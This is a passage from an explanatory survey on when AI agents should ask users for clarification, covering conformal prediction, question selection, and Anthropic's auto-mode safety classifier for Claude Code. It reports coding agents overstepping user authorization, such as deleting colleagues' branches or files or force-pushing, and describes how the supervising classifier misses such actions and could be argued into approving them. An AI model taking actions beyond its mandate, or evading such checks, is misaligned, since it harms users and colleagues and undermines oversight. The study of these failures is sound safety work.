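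The developer sets the cut-off using 400 earlier cases in which a person has recorded the right option. For each case, the developer looks up the score the model gave that option. If the robot may fail at most 15% of the time, the developer sets the cut-off so that the right option reaches it in 341 of the 400 cases (85% of 401, rounded up). In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose. For instance, if the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both remain and the robot asks.

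In symbols, with *N* past cases and an allowed failure rate ε, the method computes 1 − score for the right option in each case and takes the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of these values as *q*. The robot keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − *q*, and then:

chance that the right option is among those kept ≥ 1 − ε

This works because a new case from the same source as the 400 old ones is equally likely to take any place when all 401 are ranked by the score of their right option. It therefore has a 341 in 401 chance, just over 85%, of clearing the cut-off. This guarantee is an average over all the sets of 400 cases that the developer might have collected, so Ren and colleagues tighten the cut-off a little to make it hold for 99% of such sets. The general technique is called conformal prediction.

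When a model's scores are bad, the robot still meets its target success rate but asks more often. On kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E. With PaLM 2, a robot using a simpler rule, which adds up the highest scores until they reach a set total, had to ask in 81% of cases to match KnowNo's success rate. A robot that never asked chose the right plan 62% of the time.

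For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past task by the lowest score the model gave to any right action in it. A cut-off set on those scores covers the whole task. They tested this on a robot arm that sorted food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. The target was for 75% of plans to be right, and 76% were, compared with 41% when the robot never asked. To reach 76%, the robot needed help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials.

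The guarantee depends on several assumptions. New tasks have to come from the same source as the calibration cases, so an agent calibrated on cleanup requests has no guarantee when it moves a database. The person has to answer faithfully, the text given to the model has to describe the scene correctly, and the robot has to be able to carry out the action it chose. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. A robot that succeeds 85% of the time overall may fail much more often on unusual requests. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave also counts as the same size of error as picking the wrong soft drink, so a developer who wants to treat them differently has to set a stricter failure rate for dangerous actions.

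Later work on robots has mostly kept the cut-off and tried to reduce how often the robot asks for help. *LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether an action is feasible, so that the scores better match which actions succeed. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that the robot needs less help once the cut-off is applied, and reports substantially fewer requests for help than with ordinary fine-tuning.

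Guarantees for long agent runs are harder to get. If each of 20 steps is guaranteed to fail at most 1% of the time, the combined guarantee allows the run to fail up to 20% of the time. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method that sets the cut-offs for all stages of a pipeline jointly, but they add that standard conformal methods do not directly cover runs in which each step depends on everything the agent did before. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) still presents KnowNo as a way to limit risk when no independent check of an action exists, as is the case with a user's unstated intention.

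### Success and permission

All of these methods estimate the chance that an action is "right", and what counts as right depends on the cases a developer uses to test or calibrate them. In KnowNo's calibration cases, a person recorded what they had meant, so its guarantee is about intention. If a developer instead calibrated a coding agent on whether its commands ran and its tasks passed their tests, its confidence would measure the chance of success rather than whether the action was permitted. That confidence could correctly be high for the branch deletion, even if the human had not permitted it.

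*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats the expected outcome and alignment with the user's intent as separate factors in a machine's assessment of its own competence. The paper shows how to compute two of its five factors, the expected outcome and the quality of the planner. It leaves alignment with intent for future work, along with the remaining two factors, because alignment with intent raises fundamental difficulties.

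A record of successes can even be misleading about what the user permitted. *SNARE* (2026) observes that any command a coding agent runs while carrying out a task can exceed what the user authorized, yet the task still counts as complete. If an agent asked to clean up the user's branches also deletes a colleague's, the log records a finished cleanup, and an estimator trained on that log would learn that such deletions go well.

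*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a standard closer to permission. It judges an agent's actions against the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would think they had authorized. Under this standard, an agent also oversteps if it settles an ambiguity with an unjustified assumption and doesn't tell the user.

The wording of a request can change how often an agent oversteps even when the task stays the same. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they state what the user consents to. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included this statement, but did so 17.1% of the time when it was removed. Removing the statement did not make commands more likely to fail, so estimating whether a command would succeed would not have helped predict the overstepping.

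### Auto mode, a separate supervisor

The reasoning that leads an agent to propose an action also tends to make the action look acceptable to the agent. Anthropic therefore uses a second language model, a classifier, to judge actions in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code. The classifier takes the place of the user, who must approve most edits and commands in the older Manual mode.

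Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and the classifier checks only the third. The first tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions that the user's settings allow. Auto mode suspends settings broad enough to permit any command, because the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the check. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, where the user can review and reverse the changes through version control. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The designers set the tiers once, as a crude estimate of the stakes, so the classifier does not have to check actions that could do little harm.

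The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single word to block or allow the action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass, and the agent continues. If the first stage flags an action, the second re-evaluates the same material, reasoning before it decides.

That material consists of the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the output of the commands, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up. When Anthropic included both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on overstepping actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked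 things that users had plainly requested, so a checker needs the user's messages, which are the main evidence of permission.

The classifier is instructed to read the user's words narrowly. Whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a second agent, that agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them looks authorized. The classifier therefore also checks the instructions at the handover, when it can still compare them with what the user wrote.

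When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way without working around the block. Only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, does it stop the agent and turn to the user. In a scripted run, where there is nobody to ask, it ends the process instead. So the agent usually drops a doubtful action and tries something else. This suits the branch deletion, where archiving would do nearly as well, but it is less useful when the blocked action was the whole job.

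Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. To measure misses, Anthropic used 52 real actions that had overstepped, taken from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The first stage missed 6.6% of these and the full system missed 17% (about nine actions), so the second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

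In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). Cleaning up a pull request can involve a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but the user had not mentioned that. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as covering the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but no version improved more than it worsened. A model can recognize danger from the command itself, but to judge consent it has to infer what a few casual words authorize.

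As Anthropic says, whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. Careful reviewers may be rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

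Anthropic has since given the classifier more information and restricted what it may allow. The classifier receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. In auto mode, the user's consent no longer authorizes some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

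Auto mode was optional at first. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had chosen another default. An update on 25 September extended this to every plan, according to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a beginner's guide by a user (timwei, 2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked on 12 November, says that scripted runs, agents that developers build with Anthropic's toolkit, and the configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

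### When nobody has stated the rule

An outside test found much higher error rates than Anthropic's own test did. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up branches. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the key allowed, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

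Much of the gap comes from the tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets and doesn't say whose. The agent proposes to delete someone else's files as well as the user's, and the checker approves, although the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke rules like this, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. But Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which someone had noticed that the action was wrong.

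Better judgement does not help much if the rule is missing. When Yang and colleagues sent the same actions to stronger models, Codex missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code missed 1 of 24, down from 10, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, its false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Giving the checkers the output of earlier commands didn't help either. Across ten model settings, they missed 58% of the forbidden actions with the usual information and 62% with the added output. A checker that knows a file belongs to a colleague still can't tell whether an action on it is forbidden unless it also knows that colleagues' files are off limits.

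Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete. The checkers judged the same actions again.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
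| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These figures are close to best-case, because the added sentences came from the answer key and real users rarely state their limits so exactly. Extra context did help once the limits were stated. Averaged over the ten settings, misses fell to 9% with the added sentence, to 2% when the checkers also received the output of earlier commands, and to 1% with the details of each target. The agents also improved when they repeated all the tasks with the limits in the request, and none of the three proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

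The original runs also suggest a warning sign that doesn't require a confidence score. The agents proposed a forbidden action in at most 3% of cases when a request named its target, but in 31% to 75% when it gave only a range of tickets. An agent that has to work out which objects a request covers therefore has good reason to doubt that it has permission, however sure it is of the commands. In the case of the experiment files, the user could easily have said whose files they meant, which neither more samples nor a stronger checker would have revealed.

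## Choosing what to ask and in what form

Once the agent decides that asking is worthwhile, it has to choose a question. In the branch case, it could ask the user to approve the deletion, choose between two actions, say what they would do, supply a missing fact, or permit a whole class of deletions.

| Kind of question | In the branch case | What the answer reveals | Effort for the user | How it can mislead |
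|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve this action | "May I delete these branches on the server?" | Whether this deletion may go ahead | One word, after reading the list | The user says yes without reading the list |
| Choose between two | "Should I delete these branches or archive them?" | Which of the two is better | One word, after weighing both | The user dislikes both and picks the less bad one |
| Say what you would do | "How would you clean these up?" | An action, and indirectly what the user cares about | A sentence or two, and some thought | The user doesn't know that a colleague still needs one of the branches |
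| Supply a missing fact | "Did you mean local branches or remote ones?" | One fact, which may settle several actions | One word | "Remote ones" leaves open whose |
| Permit a class of actions | "May I delete any branch whose changes are already in the main code?" | Permission for this case and later ones | One word, after imagining the later cases | The class includes a branch the user forgot about |

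If an agent asks for approval to delete a list of branches from a server and the user only says no, the agent knows not to proceed but doesn't know why. The user may object to any change on the server, or only to deleting one of the branches. The agent learns more by asking what the user would do, because the answer gives it both an action it can take and evidence of the user's priorities.

However, that answer is only as reliable as the user's knowledge of the situation. *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) studies systems that a person and a machine control together. It distinguishes advisers who know the whole system from those who know only their own part, and finds that advice from the second group can make the joint result worse. Similarly, a user who would delete all branches older than a year may be wrong about a colleague's branches,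 even if they are right about their own.

By asking for a missing fact, the agent can decide about several actions at once, but it has to infer from the answer what the user would accept. A reply such as "remote ones too" is good evidence of what the user wants. Under the scheme in *Proactive Service Agents*, however, only a verified grant or withdrawal of consent changes what the agent may do.

Asking about a whole class of actions can reduce the number of later questions. The agent also has to guess less about how far an approval extends, and such guesses caused some of the misses in Anthropic's auto mode. But the user has to think about cases that haven't come up yet.

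### The best single question

Suppose the agent may ask one question with two possible answers. In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) prove that no such question is better than asking which of two actions the user prefers, provided the agent offers the right two. The same holds for three answers, or any other fixed number, if the agent offers that many actions.

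The argument applies to any two-answer question, such as "Is the server short of space?" Suppose the agent would delete the branches after a yes and archive them after a no. It could instead ask, "Should I delete them or archive them?" A user who knows their own interests will pick the better of the two, whatever the state of the server, so the chosen action will be at least as good as the one the agent would have inferred from the answer about space.

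An approval question is also a choice between two actions, but it states only one of them. An agent might ask to delete the branches, planning to archive them if the user says no. A user who doesn't know this may think the alternative is to keep the clutter, and approve the deletion even though they would prefer archiving. The agent can avoid this by naming the alternative, which takes only a few more words.

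The proof does not extend to a series of questions. Suppose the agent could leave the branches, rename them, archive them or delete them, and doesn't know how the user ranks the four actions. If each question compares one action with another, two questions can rule out at most two actions. The agent can find the best action in two questions if it first asks about groups, for example "Do you want to keep these in the list or get them out of the way?", and then, if the user wants them out of the way, "Archive or delete?" Cohn and colleagues warn that questions about groups are hard to answer unless the groups match categories people already use.

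The proof also assumes that effort depends only on the number of possible answers, so choosing between two long scripts counts as no harder than choosing between archiving and deleting. Finding the best set of options takes computation too, since 100 possible actions make nearly four million sets of four. A faster method builds the set one action at a time, and the resulting question is always worth at least 63% as much as the best one.

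### Information gain and decision value

As in standard active learning, many systems choose questions by how much the answers would reduce their uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possibility. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and close to 0 when one possibility is nearly certain. A question's expected information gain is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer.

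Suppose the coding agent can ask one of three questions. It doesn't know whether the user wants the cleanup because the list is cluttered or because the server is short of space, but it would do the same thing either way. It also doesn't know whether to sort its final summary by name or by date, and a wrong guess would lose 1. It is 95% sure that the deletion is appropriate, with the same gain of 10 and loss of 100 as before.

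| Question | Chance of each answer | Information gain | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this about clutter or about space?" | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| "Should I sort the summary by name or by date?" | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| "May I delete these branches on the server?" | 95%, 5% | 0.29 bits | 5 |

If asking a question lowers utility by 1, only the question about approving the deletion is worth asking, although it is the least informative. An agent that chose questions by information gain would ask about the user's reasons or the summary instead. It could rule out the question about reasons by measuring only its uncertainty about what to do. But it would still prefer asking about the summary to asking about the deletion, because entropy doesn't depend on the stakes.

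Information gain makes more sense than decision value when the agent has no particular decision to make. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that decision value does not directly apply to open-ended conversations, where many discoveries may be worth pursuing. Information gain also works well if each possibility calls for a different action and all mistakes are about equally bad.

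Writing code to an ambiguous request comes close to that. For instance, a user asks for a function that removes all the numbers that occur more than once in a list. Given 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, the function could return only 3, or it could keep one copy of each number and return 4, 3, 5. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have a language model resolve such ambiguities in six steps:

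1. The model writes a sample of programs that fit the request so far.
2. It writes several candidate questions, each of which is a test of the function.
3. The system runs every program on every test.
4. It scores each test by how evenly the results divide the programs. If 10 of 20 programs give one result and 10 give another, the test is worth 1 bit. If the split is 18 to 2, it is worth 0.47.
5. It puts the highest-scoring test to the user.
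6. It adds the answer to the request, so that later programs have to fit it too, and starts again.

The method uses these steps because a model may be better at writing solutions than at working out which question would distinguish between them. On HumanEval, a set of simple coding problems, 85.6% of GPT-3.5's programs were correct after four true-or-false questions chosen this way, compared with 70.8% when the model wrote its own questions. The stronger GPT-4o-mini gained only two percentage points on these problems, but 12 on the harder APPS problems, from 62.9% to 75.3%. Both models are old, but the results of Tang and colleagues suggest that recent ones still struggle to pick out the facts that matter.

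Open questions worked even better on APPS. GPT-4o-mini reached 87.2% when the system asked what the function should return instead of proposing a result for the user to confirm. But the answers came from the benchmark's correct program, so they were always right. A person would have to work out each result by hand, which takes more effort than checking a proposed one.

The method treats all candidates as equally likely, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that equal weighting helped in a game of Twenty Questions about animals. They scored the model's guesses from 0 to 10 by how high it ranked the right animal. After ten questions, GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 with equal weights, 4.1 with its own probabilities as weights, and 4.9 when it made up a question each time. In the branch case, though, equal weights would discard the evidence that made the agent 95%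 sure.

Choosing a question this way can also take a lot of computation. In the animal game, the model had to answer five candidate questions about each of 20 animals, which meant about 100 extra calls per turn. The method does not settle how to recognize that a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking.

### Ranking questions by how much they improve the plan

Three years before their proof about single questions, Cohn, Durfee and Singh compared information gain with decision value in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011). Their agent knows how its actions affect the world but not exactly what its human operator wants. It can ask what the operator would do in its present situation or in one it might meet later. It ranks these questions by expected gain, a measure from an earlier paper, *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), which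 applies the value of information to a whole plan instead of a single action. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of reward functions the operator might have, and uses them to predict what the operator would do in each situation. It then calculates how much each question's answer would improve its plan on average, and asks the question with the largest average improvement.

The rival rule is to ask about the situation where the agent is least sure what the operator would do, regardless of how likely the agent is to reach that situation or how bad a mistake there would be.

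The first test used a grid of 441 squares and 2,500 possible accounts of which areas the operator liked or disliked. A single question chosen by expected gain led to the better plan at every setting. When the agent gave most weight to the near future, the uncertainty rule did about as well as asking questions at random, because it did not prioritize squares near the agent.

At one far-sighted setting, however, the uncertainty rule did better after the fourth and fifth questions. This can happen because both rules look only one question ahead.

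Expected gain is also slow to calculate, because the agent must work out a new plan for every possible answer. In a driving simulation, evaluating a question this way took about 200 times as long as with the uncertainty rule. The agent did better with the uncertainty rule when it had less than about three seconds to choose. Combining the two methods matched or beat either one alone at every time limit. The agent ranked 16 random questions by the uncertainty rule, then spent the remaining time calculating expected gain for the most promising ones.

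A program played the operator in these experiments, but Cohn and colleagues suggest that a human operator might need a video clip or an annotated picture to understand a hypothetical traffic situation.

A choice between two actions available now needs less explanation. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot asks for such comparisons while it works. In one example, a simulated car comes up behind a slower one and can't move left. The car doesn't know whether its driver is aggressive and might want to overtake on the right, or cautious and might want to slow down, so it asks.

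Before it starts, the robot learns how good each action is under many sets of preferences. It keeps a probability for each set. At every step, it calculates the value of information for pairs of possible actions. If the highest value is above a fixed threshold, the robot asks about that pair and updates its probabilities. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

The robot allows for mistakes in the answers by assuming that a person with a given set of preferences picks action 1 over action 2 with probability:

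1 / (1 + e^(β(*Q*₂ − *Q*₁)))

*Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are what the two actions are worth to that person in the long run, and β is how reliably they pick the better one. If β is 1 and action 1 is better for them by 2 points, they would pick it 88% of the time. If the two actions are about equally good under every set of preferences, the robot learns almost nothing from the answer.

Myers and colleagues tested this value-based method with 22 people in the driving simulator. They compared it with a car that asked when it was uncertain how good its best action was, and with one that asked at random. The value-based car asked 8.2 questions on average, while the uncertainty-based car asked 10.3, about 8.5 of which repeated the previous question. Among people who cared most about speed, the value-based car missed their preferred speed by 8% and the uncertainty-based car by 15%. People also agreed more strongly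 that the value-based car had asked at the important moments, rating it 5.3 out of 7 on average against 4.0.

The method assumes the person answers immediately and can easily picture both options. Most people can compare slowing down with overtaking, but not two sets of joint movements for a robot arm. Myers and colleagues suggest showing a simulation of each movement. A coding agent could show which branches would remain after each of two commands, so the user doesn't have to read the commands.

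A robot can also ask how much better one option is than the other. In two user studies, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found that a robot learned people's preferences better from such answers than from simple choices.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

To calculate expected gain, an agent needs probabilities for what the user wants. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method that doesn't need them. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The shortest route crosses a carpet, and the robot would get it dirty. Other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving a box that may contain something fragile. The user has not said whether any of this is allowed, so the robot leaves the carpet, door and box alone until it has permission.

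The robot first works out which permissions could matter. It makes the best plan for the case where the user allows everything, and notes what that plan would change, such as the carpet. It then treats the carpet as forbidden, plans again and notes what the new plan would change. It repeats this with other combinations of forbidden items until it finds nothing new to note. The robot never asks about a door or box that none of these plans would change.

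The agent then chooses a limited number of things to ask about in a single message. For each possible selection, it finds the worst case, meaning the set of permissions under which asking about something else would have helped the most. It picks the selection with the smallest worst-case loss, a rule known as minimax regret.

For example, suppose the robot already has an acceptable route that takes 10 minutes. Crossing the carpet would take 2 minutes and moving the box would take 5, but the robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids crossing it but would have allowed moving the box. The robot then takes 10 minutes instead of 5, a loss of 5 minutes. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the user forbids moving it but would have allowed crossing the carpet, a loss of 8 minutes. The robot therefore asks about the carpet,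 because the worst-case loss is smaller.

A robot with good estimates of how likely the user is to say yes might choose differently. If there is a 5% chance that the user will allow the carpet and a 90% chance that the user will allow the box, asking about the carpet saves 0.4 minutes on average and asking about the box saves 4.5. The worst-case rule is therefore most useful when the agent has little idea what the user will say.

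In 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it handled questions about more carpets better than the search did. A simpler method that selects carpets greedily often did as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets, but did worse when the robot could ask about more, such as four out of ten relevant ones. Every method did well when the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

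The robot in these trials always started with an acceptable route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents a method for cases where it starts without one. The robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it either finds an acceptable plan or proves that none exists.

This kind of permission covers a type of change rather than a single action. Once the user says the carpet may get dirty, the robot can cross it by any route. The coding agent could likewise ask, "May I change branches that other people created?" and apply the answer to every plan it considers. But real permissions often come with conditions. For example, a user may let the robot open a door only if it closes the door afterwards. Zhang and colleagues note that such conditions can make the search much larger.

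The robot is also careful only about things its model of the world includes. If the coding agent's model doesn't record who created each branch, the agent won't ask about other people's branches, and it may delete them without treating that as a side effect.

### Asking for other kinds of help

Sometimes an agent needs information or guidance more than a judgment of its actions. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) train an agent to find objects in simulated houses, such as a mug in a kitchen. It succeeds only if it reaches the exact place the person had in mind. At any step, it can ask for a fuller description of its current location or its goal, or for an easier goal to reach first.

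The agent first learns to navigate with detailed descriptions of its surroundings. The researchers then remove much of the detail to imitate the poorer perception it would have in a real house. The agent learns by trial and error which request helps in which situation. Each request carries the same penalty as a move.

In houses it had never seen, help raised the agent's success rate from 3.0% to 19.8%. In familiar houses where it had to find a new type of object, help raised the rate from 16.4% to 78.2%. On average, the agent made about five requests and 11 moves per task.

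Much of the gain in new houses came from the intermediate goals. An agent that had full descriptions of its location and its goal throughout, but no intermediate goals, succeeded only 9.4% of the time there. Timing also mattered. An agent that made about the same number of each type of request, but mostly at random moments, succeeded 12.7% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues argue against training agents to copy the questions people ask. People rarely need to ask what objects are next to them, but a robot with poor vision may find the answer very useful. The assistant in their experiments was a program that knew the best route and always answered correctly. Its help made up for a lack of ability or information, not a lack of permission. If a user tells the coding agent to start with last spring's branches, the agent has an easier task but may still not know whether it is allowed to delete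 a colleague's work.

The best form for a question can also depend on how likely the person is to reply. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot learns which side effects to avoid. It first selects the situations it most needs to ask about, then chooses a question format by weighing how much it expects to learn, how much effort the answer takes, and how likely the person is to give one. A coding agent could likewise send a yes-or-no question to a user who is on their phone, even though an open question might get a fuller answer from someone at a desk.

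## Planning when to ask during a long task

In a long task, one-step lookahead can stop an agent from asking questions that are useful only in combination.

Suppose an agent has to report the sales of two offices. Each office records its prices either with or without tax, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. The agent should put the figures in one table if the offices record prices the same way, and in two tables if they don't. The right choice earns 10 points, the wrong one earns 0, and each question subtracts 1. Each manager knows only how their own office records prices, so the agent can't find out with one question whether the offices match.

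If the agent acts now, it is right half the time and averages 5. If it asks one manager and hears "with tax", the other office is still equally likely to match or differ. The agent is still right only half the time, and it averages 4 because each question lowers its score by 1. If it asks both managers, it always chooses correctly and scores 8. With one-step lookahead, the agent compares only 4 with 5, so it never asks either manager.

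Now suppose one table is right only if both offices include tax. Without asking, the agent would make two tables, which is right 75% of the time and averages 7.5. Asking one question and then acting averages 6.5, so one-step lookahead again rules out asking. The best plan is to ask one manager, then ask the other only if the first says yes. That takes 1.5 questions on average and yields 8.5. Sending both questions at once yields 8, but it may be better if the agent would otherwise sit idle waiting for the first reply.

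Many methods for gathering evidence repeatedly pick the best next item. When each new item adds less than the one before, the items chosen this way are worth at least 63% as much as the best possible selection. But Krause and Guestrin prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information does not always follow this pattern, because an agent may need several answers before it has reason to change its action. In the first version of the office example, the first answer is worth nothing and the second is worth 5.

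Unreliable answers can cause the same problem. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) describes a choice between an item worth exactly 1 and another whose value is uncertain but averages 0. The program can measure the second item, but the measurements are very noisy. Making one measurement is worse than making none, making two is equally good, and making three is better. A program that considers one measurement at a time takes the first item and never measures the other. Similarly, if a user's hurried replies are unreliable, an agent that considers one question at a time could decide never to ask, even when asking several would be worthwhile.

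The agent could avoid both failures by valuing several questions together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten possible questions, there are 30,240 ways to ask five of them in order. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that practitioners have relied on the one-step approximation for this reason. They instead estimate the value of a long series of tests using the statistical properties of large samples.

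### Questions and actions in one plan

A more general approach is to plan questions and actions together. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) applies this approach to an assistant working alongside a person. The two take turns and share the same reward. The assistant observes the surroundings and everything the person does, but not the person's goal, which stays the same throughout the task. The problem is therefore a POMDP in which the goal is the hidden part of the state.

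The assistant updates its belief after each thing the person does:

new probability of a goal ∝ old probability × chance that someone with that goal would have done this

In the branch case, suppose the agent starts at 70% for "local branches only" and 30% for "remote ones too". It then sees the user list the branches on the server. If 10% of users with the first goal would do that and 60% of users with the second, multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.07 and 0.18. The agent's belief in "remote ones too" rises to 0.18 / (0.07 + 0.18), or 72%, without asking the user.

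*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) calls this kind of problem an assistance POMDP. It credits Shah et al. (2020) with showing that finding the best way to help a person whose behaviour follows a fixed pattern is equivalent to solving one. If the agent can ask questions, the solution is a single policy that covers both asking and acting. The agent can therefore start work before it has asked all its questions, and postpone a question until the answer matters.

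For example, the coding agent needs to know where the user keeps archives only if it finds a branch with unfinished work. Suppose the chance of that is 20%. Asking at the start always carries a penalty of 1, while waiting to see whether the question arises carries an average penalty of 0.2. But if the user will have gone home by then, and the delay raises the penalty for asking to 6, the average penalty for waiting is 1.2. The agent should then ask at the start, even though it will probably never use the answer.

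A limit on the number of questions can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the agent may ask only once. Asking now is worth 3, but there is a 50% chance that a question worth 10 will come up later, so waiting is worth 5 on average. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu et al., 2025) develops a method for deciding when to request help under such a limit. The method reuses one set of data on the effects of help for different limits.

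If the user is asleep, the agent has to choose what to do before it can get an answer. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models this as a POMDP in which the agent learns the true goal at some later time and learns nothing more about it until then. The solution balances the agent's expected reward against its ability to pursue a range of possible goals afterwards. In the branch case, the agent could spend the night checking which branches contain unfinished work, since that is useful whatever the user wants. Deleting the branches would make it impossible to satisfy a user who wanted to keep them.

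### Approximating the best plan

Exact planning is feasible only for small or unusually simple problems. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for their assistant is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. Known methods for such problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows.

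Planning when to ask is hard partly because there are so many possible situations. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, and the work of exact planning can grow exponentially with the number of combinations. Krause and Guestrin found a fast exact method for choosing observations when the unknown facts form a chain, such as hourly temperature readings in which each reading depends directly only on its neighbours. They also proved that the problem becomes intractable for structures only slightly more complicated than a chain.

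The worst cases in the proof by Fern and colleagues are artificial, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Real people usually reveal their goals sooner. Fern and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. For each possible goal, they work out how good each action would be if the assistant knew that goal, then average the results using the assistant's current probabilities:

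score of an action = Σ (probability of the goal) × (value of the action if that were the goal)

With this shortcut, the assistant assumes that all doubt will disappear after the next step, so it gives no credit to an action for providing information. In the office example, acting now would score 5, asking 9 and waiting 10, because the assistant expects to know the answer in a moment. Waiting makes sense when the person is busy with the task, since their next move may reveal the goal, but an agent whose user has left would keep waiting. Fern and colleagues suggest that searching a few steps ahead would let the assistant handle questions, but their experiments did not include questions.

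The experiments show how much an assistant can learn by watching. Twelve computer science students played a game in which they crossed a grid to fetch an object, opening a door at each step, while the assistant tried to open the right door for them. Two versions of the shortcut reduced the students' actions by 51% and 55%. Opening doors at random would have reduced them by 25%, and knowing the goal from the start would have reduced them by 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the reductions were 54% and 64%. The version that saved less tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others. The designers did not let either version pour ingredients, because pouring is irreversible.

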